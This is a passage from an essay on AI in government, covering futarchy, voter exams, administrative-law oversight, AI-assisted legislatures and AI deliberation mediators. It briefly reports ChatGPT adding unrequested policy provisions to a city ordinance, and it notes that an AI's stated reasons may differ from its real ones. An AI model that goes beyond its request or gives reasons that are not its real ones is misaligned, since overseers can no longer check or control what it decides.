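Futarchy, a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, would settle such weights publicly and in advance. His paper *Futarchy* sums up the idea as "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure, inequality and the environment. People would then bet on how policies would affect that measure. If the betting market clearly showed that a proposal would raise expected welfare, the proposal would become law.

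Hanson thinks governments often adopt bad policies that some people already knew were bad. He doesn't think putting those people in charge would help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A betting market lets anyone claim to know better, but they lose money if they are wrong. As evidence that such markets work, he notes that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racetrack experts, and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

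In the province, the council would first define a welfare index from 0 to 100, including a weight for each death. Traders could then buy two contracts. Each would pay the value of the index in ten years, one only if the province builds the basins and the other only if it builds the walls. The market would refund every bet on the rejected scheme. If the basins contract trades at 62 and the walls contract at 60, the province would build the basins.

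This removes much of the laundering, because the law states how much weight a death gets. But any index leaves things out. If this one ignores the villagers' attachment to their land, traders have no reason to consider it, and the market will favour policies that sacrifice it for a slightly higher score.

### Can a price guide a choice?

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices don't measure what a policy would cause. For example, traders betting on what Tesla's share price would be if the board fired Elon Musk may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but also that the board's chair would fire Musk only out of a hatred strong enough to wreck the company. The price would then be low even though firing Musk would, by itself, help.

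Making the market's choice binding doesn't remove the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, traders buy contracts on two coins, and the organisers toss the coin whose contract has the higher price. That contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the organisers refund all bets on the other coin. You know that coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. You think there is a 59 percent chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, yet you should pay more for coin B. If coin B always lands tails, other traders may find out and push its price below coin A's, in which case you get your money back. Risky policies could attract inflated bids for the same reason.

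A commenter on the post replied that this works only for options that seem unlikely to win. If your own bids could make coin B the winner, your bet may stand, so the market might still rank the best option first even if its other prices were wrong. Dynomight disputed this.

In *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, Hanson answers that traders will use what they know about causes instead of reasoning like naive statisticians. He accepts that prices can mislead when decision-makers know more than traders do. To address this, he proposes announcing exactly when the decision will happen and letting the decision-makers and their associates trade beforehand, so that the price reflects what they know.

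But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by making a worse option win. Suppose the true values are 62 for the basins and 58 for the walls, but the market prices them at 60 and 40. The last trader could earn up to 2 points a contract by correcting the price of the basins, or up to 18 by raising the price of the walls to 58 and pushing the basins down to 57. The walls would then win, and the market would refund her bets on the basins.

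The same paper mentions work by Yiling Chen on decision rules that include some randomness. If every option has a chance of going ahead, every forecast might be tested, which makes honest forecasts more profitable. But the province would occasionally have to build the scheme with the worse market forecast, and explain this to the people left unprotected.

People who propose policies can also distort prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines a version that uses markets to judge proposals by their effect on the price of a digital token. It concludes that a robust system can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic, partly because it needs human reviewers. Those reviewers would have much of the power that futarchy was supposed to give the market.

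### AI traders and a trial with play money

AI forecasters could trade in these markets alongside people, or replace them. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes artificial prediction markets, in which software agents trade with one another to produce a probability. Dominus found no forecaster that reliably beat an existing market price, so AI traders would probably be most useful where no good price exists yet. For example, few people would bet on a rural flood scheme, but AI traders could supply a price cheaply.

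Adding more bots wouldn't automatically improve the market price. In the Metaculus tournament that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, a much wider gap than for the team of the ten best bots. A market can correct for this by taking money from bad forecasters, but only if they have money to lose.

Very good AI traders could also drive people away. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) points out that fully rational agents could reduce trading in some markets. If you know that the other side is better informed, their offer to trade suggests that the price favours them, so you decline. The villager who knows which culvert blocks every November might stop betting, and the price would no longer reflect what she knows. In the paper's simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules, so the design of the market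 matters as much as the quality of the forecasters.

Optimism, a cryptocurrency organisation, tried futarchy in 2025. A betting market and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of its digital tokens. The aim was to increase users' deposits in Optimism's family of networks over the next 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part, using play money, after the organisers filtered out 4,122 suspected bots.

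The market and the council agreed on two projects. The market's picks attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer. Traders had predicted about $239 million of growth for their five projects, roughly $200 million too high, and the project they ranked first gained nothing.

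Someone who voted on the council's side complained that the council had little more than a list of names to work from, though Optimism replied that it had been free to run its usual process. The two sides' selections differed by only three projects each, so the trial can't establish which method chooses better. The forecasts are more informative, because errors that large would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether a policy was worth its cost, though using real money might reduce them.

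### Giving competent voters more power

Futarchy gives more influence to people who forecast well. Some forms of epistocracy would instead give more votes to people who know more, or take votes away from people who know too little. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) defends taking votes away by appealing to a "competence principle". Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly change their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.

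Brennan argues that the state shouldn't enforce a jury's guilty verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence, believed a conspiracy theory, or convicted the man because he is a Muslim. This holds even if the man happens to be guilty and the same jurors decided all their other cases carefully. Voters also impose major decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan thinks they owe those people the same care. He would make citizens pass an exam in basic social science and facts about the candidates before they could vote, and suggests trying this first in one US state.

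Estlund objects that reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters. Brennan answers that voting ages have the same defect. They exclude some capable seventeen-year-olds and admit some incompetent adults, yet most people consider this a minor injustice. He thinks an exam would be about as bad, and that anyone who studied could hope to pass. But a government could change an exam to keep its opponents from voting, and it can't change people's ages. Brennan himself warns that parties and interest groups might try to control the exam.

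An AI examiner could fix some of a written exam's faults. Brennan describes a voter who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. A written exam would fail her, but an AI examiner could ask whom she relies on and why. It still couldn't settle what voters need to know. Someone who cares most about civil liberties might reasonably think economics irrelevant to a particular election, so people who require economics on the exam are making a value judgment about what matters. Values laundering can therefore occur in choosing exam questions, just as it can in building a flood model.

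Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that no exam can identify competent voters. Brennan's examples of bad electorates include immoral and corrupt ones, so a competent voter must know which policies are morally permissible and also be motivated to vote for them. An exam can test knowledge and reasoning, but people will lie about their motives. If officials look instead for a sign of good motives, such as volunteering, people who want to vote will start volunteering, and the sign will gradually become useless. Kogelmann expects enough people to do this, since sports fans spend a lot of time and money cheering for teams whose results they can't affect.

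AI could try to infer people's motives from years of their messages and purchases. But people would learn to fake good motives, and the government would have to monitor its citizens' private lives to decide who may vote.

A supporter of exams could still argue that removing ignorant voters would help even if some selfish ones remained. Kogelmann replies that a car with two faults is not safer than a car with five if the two occur more often. Knowledgeable voters, for example, tend to be more partisan and might also be less moral. He admits that nobody knows which system would commit more injustice. His argument therefore shows that an exam cannot guarantee a competent electorate, but an exam might still improve the electorate.

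### Who would lose their votes

Brennan expects that if the United States introduced an exam now, the people who passed would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and male. According to the demographic objection, this would make the exam unjust. In Estlund's version, the problem is the biases that educated voters may share, not unequal representation in itself.

Brennan replies that if past oppression keeps some groups from passing the exam, the injustice lies in the oppression and not in the exam, just as it isn't unjust to require surgeons to have medical degrees. The comparison is weak because a good surgeon uses her skill to help whoever her patient is, while a well-informed voter can use her knowledge against the people who failed.

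A better reply is to adjust the votes so that they represent everyone. Kogelmann describes a system called simulated oracle, in which people who pass a test also vote on behalf of those in their demographic group who fail. The political scientist Scott Althaus similarly used statistics to estimate what Americans would want if everyone had full political knowledge and the population was otherwise the same. He found that their preferences would differ systematically from their actual ones. AI could attempt this in finer detail by simulating how each voter would choose with better information.

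Suppose 60 percent of the province's voters live in the capital and 40 percent in the villages, but 80 percent of those who pass the exam live in the capital. Among those who pass, 30 percent of the capital's residents and 90 percent of the villagers prefer the basins. If the province counts only their votes and weights them equally, the basins get 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 percent and lose. If it reweights those votes to match where all its voters live, the basins get 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 percent and win.

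Brennan argues in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that certain forms of epistocracy avoid the objection entirely, and reweighting is plausibly one of them. But reweighting assumes that the villagers who fail would agree with those who pass if they knew more. If the villagers who pass mostly own houses on higher ground, they may care less about floods than their neighbours, and reweighting by district would not reveal this difference.

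People who lose the right to vote can no longer threaten to vote politicians out. Kogelmann argues that politicians have reason not to anger even groups that seldom vote, because those groups might turn out next time. *Epistocracy and Public Interests* (2021) similarly argues that governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. It finds that only two of the six forms of epistocracy it examines preserve this advantage. A simulated vote seems a poor substitute, since the people it represents can't surprise the government that runs the simulation.

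### How the law controls experts

Governments have long delegated decisions to experts. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, which governs expert agencies. Congress and the courts face two problems in overseeing these agencies. They usually know less than the agency does, and the agency may drift from its purpose or serve the industry it regulates. Caputo considers letting AI systems help govern AI, but a province with an AI flood planner would have the same two problems.

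Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates major questions. US courts have accepted some very broad principles, so an instruction to protect lives and property might qualify. To prevent values laundering, the province would need a stricter rule requiring the council itself to set any figure that could reverse the result.

Agencies must also give reasons, consider the evidence on the record, and let the public comment on proposed rules. Caputo stresses that the reasons must be the true ones, not justifications the agency thought of afterwards. Judges who couldn't design a flood wall can still check whether the planners considered what villagers told them about the culverts. This kind of review requires each decision to be made competently, as Brennan demands, without taking away anyone's vote. It is harder to apply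 to an AI system, whose stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting such systems will eventually give courts more assurance than they have about human officials.

The safeguards also make government slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which complex problems require expert agencies, but expertise makes their decisions harder to oversee, and the procedures that compensate for this pile up. A recent revision of the US standard for fine-particle air pollution changed one number, but it took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

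The Supreme Court has responded by moving power away from agencies. In 2024 it stopped deferring to their interpretations of the law, and in June 2026 it overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Over the same period, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo thinks the court is right that government has become too hard to understand, but wrong to make it less capable. He would rather use AI to help judges, legislators and the public examine what agencies do.

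Caputo also proposes new rules for the AI that agencies themselves use. An agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, versions and test results, and courts would defer to the agency if it had audited the system against set standards. If an update in effect amended the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to repeat the public process. In the flood case, an update that raised the value the system assigns to an averted death from €28 million to €32 million would switch the province from walls to basins. Without a rule like Caputo's, this could happen with no vote or hearing and no councillor noticing.

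## Legislatures advised by AI

In an AI-advised legislature, AI systems help elected members prepare their votes, but the members keep the final say on both goals and policies. Under technocracy, they set the goals and leave the choice of policies to others. The river province's councillors would read an AI analysis of the walls and the basins, argue about it and vote. If an update changed the value of a life used in the analysis, they could still choose whichever scheme they preferred.

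Most parliaments already use AI in modest ways. *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, puts the share at 88 percent, based on preliminary data. That figure covers uses from transcribing speeches to analysing bills. COSAC, the conference of EU affairs committees, surveyed parliamentary chambers in the European Union in early 2026 for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the 36 that answered, 18 used AI to draft or summarise documents, 16 to find information and 14 to translate. Only five used it to analyse bills, and another five had no plans to use AI.

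Official answers miss what people do on their own. The IPU describes "shadow AI", meaning tools that members and staff use without their parliament's approval, and treats it as a sign that the approved tools don't meet their needs. Several parliaments told the IPU that offering a supported alternative worked better than a ban. In US state legislatures, a fifth of staff reported using AI by the end of 2024 and another two-fifths were considering it, according to Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

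### From reading letters to recommending votes

AI assistance influences the result of a vote when the system makes a choice that could reasonably have gone another way and members vote without seeing the alternative. This can happen long before anyone asks a system how to vote.

The way an AI system summarises public submissions can influence how legislators vote. Suppose a province choosing between flood walls and basins receives 10,000 letters. Copies of one campaign letter in favour of the walls make up 9,500 of them, and six come from villagers who warn that the culvert draining the proposed basins blocks every November. A summary organised by how often people made each point would leave out the culvert, while one organised by what could make a scheme fail would start with it. Both would be accurate, but councillors might vote differently depending on which one they read.

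Conflicts with existing law are easier to check, because the system can point to the clause in question. The Italian Senate, for example, has a program that recognises references to legislation. But ChatGPT gave a member of the European Parliament bad legal advice, and the parliament's lawyers spent two days showing that it was wrong, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. That mistake was discovered, but if a system wrongly tells a member that her amendment would be unlawful, she may drop it, and no lawyer will check the advice.

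Software also sorts amendments in both chambers of the French parliament and in the Italian Senate. Italy has a particular reason to want such tools, because in 2015 the senator Roberto Calderoli used a computer program to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president refused to accept them. The Italian Senate told COSAC that AI could be misused for obstruction in the same way. If sorting software marks two amendments as duplicates when they differ in one important word, the chamber may vote on only one of them, which can affect the result.

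The French government has a tool for summarizing amendments, LLaMandement, which its tax administration built on Meta's open model Llama. The summaries mainly serve the officials who prepare the government's response to each amendment. The tool therefore strengthens ministers at least as much as the members of parliament who question them, although Schneier and Sanders describe it as help for parliament.

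AI systems have more room to make policy choices when they draft laws. In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. ChatGPT's draft also included a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and an exemption from water bills if the city missed it. Both may be sensible, but they are policy choices that no councillor had asked for. Rosário read the draft, liked the additions, and submitted the ordinance without telling his 35 colleagues where it came from. The council passed it unanimously.

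An AI's forecast of a bill's effects is harder for members to check, since few of them could redo it. It also leaves room for values laundering, for example in the choice of which effects to count.

The most direct advice an AI could give a legislator is to vote yes or no, but none of the uses that COSAC describes goes this far. Members already take such advice from their party's whips, but voters can punish a party for bad advice, which they can't do to a program. Even so, a recommendation is in one way less worrying than a summary, because a member can see and reject a recommendation but may not notice what a summary leaves out.

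### AI text in Swedish motions

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) looks for AI-written passages in Swedish motions, which are written proposals from members of parliament. The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology and Edinburgh Napier University, started with 1,400 motions written before chatbots were widely available. They had Google's Gemini summarise each one and then, in a separate session, write a new motion from the summary, which gave them human and AI texts on the same subjects.

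They used these texts to train a detector that gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. Weights are positive for wording more typical of AI and negative for wording more typical of people. The detector adds up the weights, and a total above zero suggests AI use. No single word decides the result. In an English example, replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which people use more often, lowered the total only from 13.6 to 8.8, still above zero.

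The researchers then ran the detector on real motions in two ways. When they tested paragraphs separately and ignored those with totals close to zero, 9.4 percent of motions from the 2025–26 session contained at least one AI paragraph. When they tested each motion as a whole, they flagged 6.5 percent. Three sessions earlier, the figures were 1.7 and 0.1 percent. They found no motion that disclosed the use of AI.

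To estimate the error rate, the researchers applied the same tests to motions from 2021–22, before ChatGPT, when almost every detection had to be a mistake. The paragraph test wrongly flagged 0.99 percent of these motions, and the whole-text test flagged 0.03 percent, a single motion. If the paragraph test still has that error rate, about 8.5 percent of the recent motions contained AI text. The true share could be higher, because the detector can miss AI text that someone has edited. The study also excluded motions of fewer than 2,000 characters, about half of those filed since 2021, so its figures describe only the longer ones.

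*Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that the analysis found no large differences between parties. These passages have probably changed few laws so far, since the Swedish parliament rejects nearly all of its members' motions. But voters can also learn from a motion what their representative thinks and cares about, and they learn less if a chatbot supplied the arguments.

### Lawmaking in the Emirates

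The United Arab Emirates has announced a much more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would link the country's laws to court rulings and data from public services. AI would use these links to track what each law does and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Two months later, it announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

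The announcements don't show how much of the drafting AI now does, and the 70 percent figure was a forecast. Unlike most parliaments' plans, this one would have AI advise the cabinet, which prepares federal laws for the rulers of the seven emirates to ratify. The Federal National Council, half of whose 40 members are appointed, can discuss bills and recommend changes but can't block them. If the system made a bad suggestion and ministers accepted it, no elected body could stop it. Faster lawmaking might also leave people less time to object.

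### Less dependence on lobbyists and ministers

Legislators with few staff often get their expertise from people who want something in return. A 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years, US state legislators introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by interest groups. More than 2,100 of these bills became law. Schneier and Sanders would prefer a legislator to use a trustworthy AI tool under her exclusive control to turn her principles into legal language.

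That would remove one of lobbyists' advantages, although they would still have campaign money and contacts. The benefit depends on the tool being trustworthy and on nobody else controlling it. Schneier and Sanders themselves warn that legislators who use AI mainly to write up what party leaders or interest groups want will give away their power.

Dependence on the executive may be a bigger problem, at least in Europe. In COSAC's survey, 29 chambers ask their government for explanatory material when an EU proposal is especially complex or important, and 31 use the government's input when they assess whether the EU should leave a matter to its member states. Parliaments are supposed to check what ministers tell them, but in these cases they rely on ministers for much of their information. An AI system that read the proposal itself could give a committee a second opinion the same afternoon.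 The committee would lose most of this benefit if the government also supplied the AI.

Small parliaments could gain the most from AI. Malta's parliament is one of only two in the survey that use AI to track EU legislation, a task for which a larger parliament might employ a team. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes how the National Assembly of Mauritius first adopted rules for AI and then built a portal that draws on its own records. A member who asks such a system about a bill's status should get an answer based on the assembly's files instead of an unsupported one from a chatbot.

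The same parliaments may find it hardest to check what they get. The IPU identifies capacity as a bigger obstacle than funding, and very few parliaments have created jobs dedicated to AI. Sharing systems and specialists would help. There is little evidence yet that AI improves legislation. Of the 33 chambers that told COSAC about benefits, 24 reported saving time on drafting or research, but the survey didn't measure whether they used that time to examine bills more carefully.

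### Power over the agenda

Whoever controls which options a legislature considers, and in what order, can sometimes determine the result without casting a vote. Suppose the province's 30 councillors are choosing between walls, basins and relocation, which means paying villagers to move away from the river. Ten prefer walls to basins and basins to relocation. Another ten prefer basins, then relocation, then walls. The last ten prefer relocation, then walls, then basins. In a series of two-way votes, with everyone voting for the option they like better, the order decides the winner:

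| First vote | Winner, 20 to 10 | Second vote | Final result, 20 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls or basins | Walls | Walls or relocation | Relocation |
| Basins or relocation | Basins | Basins or walls | Walls |
| Relocation or walls | Relocation | Relocation or basins | Basins |

A system that scheduled the votes could therefore bring about any of the three results, even if every councillor voted freely. It could do this without preferring any result. For example, it might schedule the two most similar amendments first to keep the agenda tidy.

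This is an extreme case, since opinions don't always split this way and many parliaments have fixed rules about the order of votes. Human chairs and party leaders already have agenda power. The danger is greatest where the rules leave room for judgement, such as in choosing which proposals a committee has time for. A chair who uses AI for this could publish the proposed agenda with a list of everything the system merged or left out, and let any party restore an item. Members would then take their objections to a human chair, who can be asked to defend the choice.

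### The same advice for every side

Legislatures rely on disagreement to find mistakes. Suppose a bill contains a serious flaw and each of five committee members has a 30 percent chance of spotting it. If they read the bill independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Now suppose all five stop reading closely and rely on the same AI system, which spots such flaws 60 percent of the time. Each member is twice as likely to learn of the flaw, but the committee's chance of catching it falls to 60 percent.

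The members would do best to use the system and read the bill themselves. If their mistakes were independent of the system's, the committee would catch the flaw about 93 percent of the time. In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, because people who have just read a reassuring AI report may look less carefully.

Giving all sides the same advice can also be useful. Parliamentary research services do it on purpose, so that members can argue about what to do without first arguing about facts such as the size of the deficit. Shared advice makes most sense for facts that somebody has checked. An opposition party that wants criticism of a bill would do better to use a different system, or at least to ask a different question, such as what the strongest case against the bill is.

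### Dependence on a few suppliers

A parliament that builds its own AI platform may still rely on other companies' models. The European Parliament is building a platform that gives its members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of these companies, only Mistral is European. The parliament also votes on laws that regulate these companies, so they have an interest in some of the bills their models might advise on.

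A supplier can also withdraw a model. One parliament told the IPU meeting that a commercial model it used was switched off with little warning. The IPU recommends that parliaments list what they depend on, plan for disruptions and make sure they can move their work to another system. It doesn't think complete technological independence is realistic or even desirable. A parliament that runs an open model on its own computers, as the French tax administration could with Llama, is safer from a sudden shutdown, but the model will still have any slant it acquired in the developer's training.

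### Members who don't know their own bills

Rosário's colleagues in Porto Alegre knew what the ordinance did, even if they didn't know who had written it. But a member might sponsor a long, technical bill that she couldn't explain. This would damage accountability in Bovens's sense, because she couldn't justify the bill to the chamber or to voters.

Long before AI, legislators voted for bills they hadn't read, often trusting a colleague who had. AI might improve on this, since a member can ask it what a clause would mean for a farmer in her district. But trusting a colleague works because at least one person in the chamber knows the bill well. If everyone assumes that the AI has taken care of the details, there may be no member who knows the bill well enough to advise the others.

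Staff can also lose knowledge. The IPU warns that AI is taking over tasks that used to teach junior employees how their institution works. A parliament might not notice the loss for ten years, until it needed senior clerks who could tell when the AI was wrong. It could protect some of this knowledge by having junior staff do part of the work themselves and compare their results with the AI's. A committee could also require members who sponsor bills to answer questions about them without help from AI, which would test their understanding better than asking who wrote the text.

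### Disclosure and the European Parliament's resolution

Many parliaments are still writing their rules. Rey reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI use on every institutional document. Nobody can cite a fully automated document as an official source, however good it is. A rule like this makes clear that a person must take responsibility, but a few small edits might move a document into a better category.

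POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works with legislatures, would permanently reserve some functions for people, including voting, signing and authenticating the official record. Other work could involve more AI, depending on the stakes. This is a sensible minimum, although the example of the three flood schemes shows that people can cast every vote and still have little control over the result.

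Members of the European Parliament don't have to disclose that AI helped them write an amendment, a question or a speech, but staff have had to label such work since 2024. On 4 November 2026, the parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating it with colleagues (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Officials were worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that don't exist. They are preparing guidelines on openness, confidential files and checking, but the parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to make the guidelines binding on members.

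The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap. Its transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, cover AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. But they exempt text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A member who reads and signs an AI-drafted amendment could probably rely on that exemption.

Eight days after Metsola's speech, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and European integration by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Parliament accepted that AI could support EU lawmaking but insisted on human oversight. It wanted people to remain responsible for political decisions, none of which should be "purely automated", according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). It also proposed creating an "AI observatory" to support parliamentary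 committees and adding a right to "algorithmic transparency" to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The resolution is not binding, as Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes. It came from an own-initiative report, a procedure the parliament uses to state its position without a legislative proposal. It therefore places no legal duty on members to disclose their use of AI. Changing the Charter would require every member state to agree.

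Even if the resolution were binding, its effect would depend heavily on the word "purely", just as the effect of Article 22 of the GDPR depends on "solely". Porto Alegre's ordinance would have passed the resolution's test because elected councillors voted for the text that ChatGPT wrote.

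## AI that helps citizens deliberate

AI mediators help residents work out what they want before anyone drafts a law, and the residents accept or reject the result. The residents of Porto Alegre, by contrast, had no part in writing the ordinance about their water meters.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which democracies want to count everyone equally, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully about the issue, but struggle to do all three at once. A referendum achieves the first two aims but not the third. A citizens' assembly treats its members equally and gives them time to think, but it excludes nearly everyone else. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by the makers of the best-known AI mediator, asks whether software that can read thousands of opinions might ease this conflict.

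### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind's mediator takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, typically of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion had six steps:

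1. Everyone spent five minutes privately writing their opinion, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote many candidate statements of the group's view.
3. A second model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best candidates. Participants then ranked these themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
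5. Everyone privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system used the critiques to write and select revised statements. Participants ranked those too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

This took about 15 minutes. The participants never spoke to one another, so the system worked like a mediator who meets each side separately.

Language models often write several versions of the same statement, so the voting rule must keep similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose five residents of the river province discuss the flood schemes, and the model produces three nearly identical compromises and one statement in favour of the walls. Three residents prefer any compromise to the walls, but each has a different favourite version. If the system counted only first choices, the walls statement would win with two votes, against one for each compromise.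 A rule that compares statements in pairs avoids this, because the walls statement loses to each compromise by three votes to two. The developers found that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

### What the experiments found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Groups preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

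The AI's narrow win was over amateurs, and its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view or summarising opinions fairly. The AI's practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

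Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise it by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly equal to one such change in every five discussions. In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. But groups converged about as much when a human mediator had written the winning statement, which suggests that mediation brought people together whether a human or an AI did it.

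The results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people who represented the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most such assemblies, this one heard no expert testimony, and the system can't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that the river hadn't flooded for fifty years, the group statement would probably repeat the mistake.

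These are early results from a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest later test is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations among charities while AI facilitators took part in their live written conversations. The facilitators did not significantly improve consensus, yet participants consistently preferred having one. Participants mainly said it made the discussion more inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. The facilitators also measurably steered the groups. The study doesn't refute the earlier finding, because its facilitators ran live conversations instead of drafting statements, but it does show that people's satisfaction with a mediator is poor evidence that it has helped them.

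### A trial in London

Camden, a London borough, tried several AI tools when it consulted residents about care for older and disabled adults between September 2025 and March 2026. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes four phases. First, more than 1,200 residents wrote online about what would matter most to them, and a panel of 41 discussed the results. Over 550 people then commented, and 30 panel members returned to agree on what residents should be able to expect from the council, the government and one another. Excluding staff costs, the delivery budget was £31,500, or about £21 for each of the roughly 1,500 people involved.

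The panel had decided that 73 percent support would count as consensus, and each set of expectations got between 83 and 97 percent. But the AI tools contributed much less than planned. The council didn't use one platform's predictions of how residents would vote, because the supplier hadn't resolved the council's technical questions. Another platform, which was supposed to let small groups manage their own discussions, still needed human facilitators, and participants had to rush through 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds. Hardly anyone used a chatbot that drew its answers from trusted documents. The panel held its final sessions on ordinary video calls.

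Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank that led the trial, reports that 83 to 93 percent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in the groups without a facilitator. But there were many silences, and one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word". As in the charity experiment, people could feel that a discussion was inclusive even when some of them barely took part.

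### A statement for every large enough group

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Sometimes a council would learn more from several statements that show where people stand. Sara Fish and colleagues developed a method for producing these, called generative social choice. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) explains that ordinary voting methods can only choose from a fixed list of options. In generative social choice, a language model writes statements, including ones nobody proposed, and predicts how much each person would like them.

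The method also has to choose statements that represent people fairly. If 100 residents take part and the council wants five statements, the method assigns 20 residents to each statement, which should represent their views. It must also satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. The condition is broken if, for some rating *r*, at least 20 people would all rate the same statement (even one nobody has written yet) at *r* or higher, but each of them is assigned to a statement they rate below *r*.

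Suppose 48 of the residents want walls, 20 want basins, 20 want compensation for farmers whose fields flood, and 12 want the province to pay villagers to move away. Each resident rates a statement of their own position 10 out of 10 and statements of the other positions 0. If the council took the five most popular statements, all five could be in favor of walls, because each would have 48 supporters. This would break the condition, because the 20 residents who want basins would all rate a basins statement 10 but every chosen statement 0.

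The method instead fills the five places one at a time. For each place, it looks for the statement whose twentieth-highest rating, among people it hasn't yet assigned, is as high as possible. It then assigns that statement to the 20 of them who rate it highest. In this example, two places go to the walls, one to the basins and one to the farmers. That leaves eight supporters of the walls and 12 of moving. Neither group is large enough for a statement of its own, so the model has to find one that all 20 can accept. It might propose that the province tell every household its flood risk and help pay for either protection or a move. If all 20 would rate that statement a 7, and no other statement does better, it takes the last place.

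To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at *r* or higher, and consider the first of them whom the method assigns to a statement. All 20 were still available at that point, so the method could have picked the statement they share. The one it did pick must therefore have had a twentieth-highest rating of at least *r*. This person was among the 20 who rated it highest, so they also rate it at least *r*.

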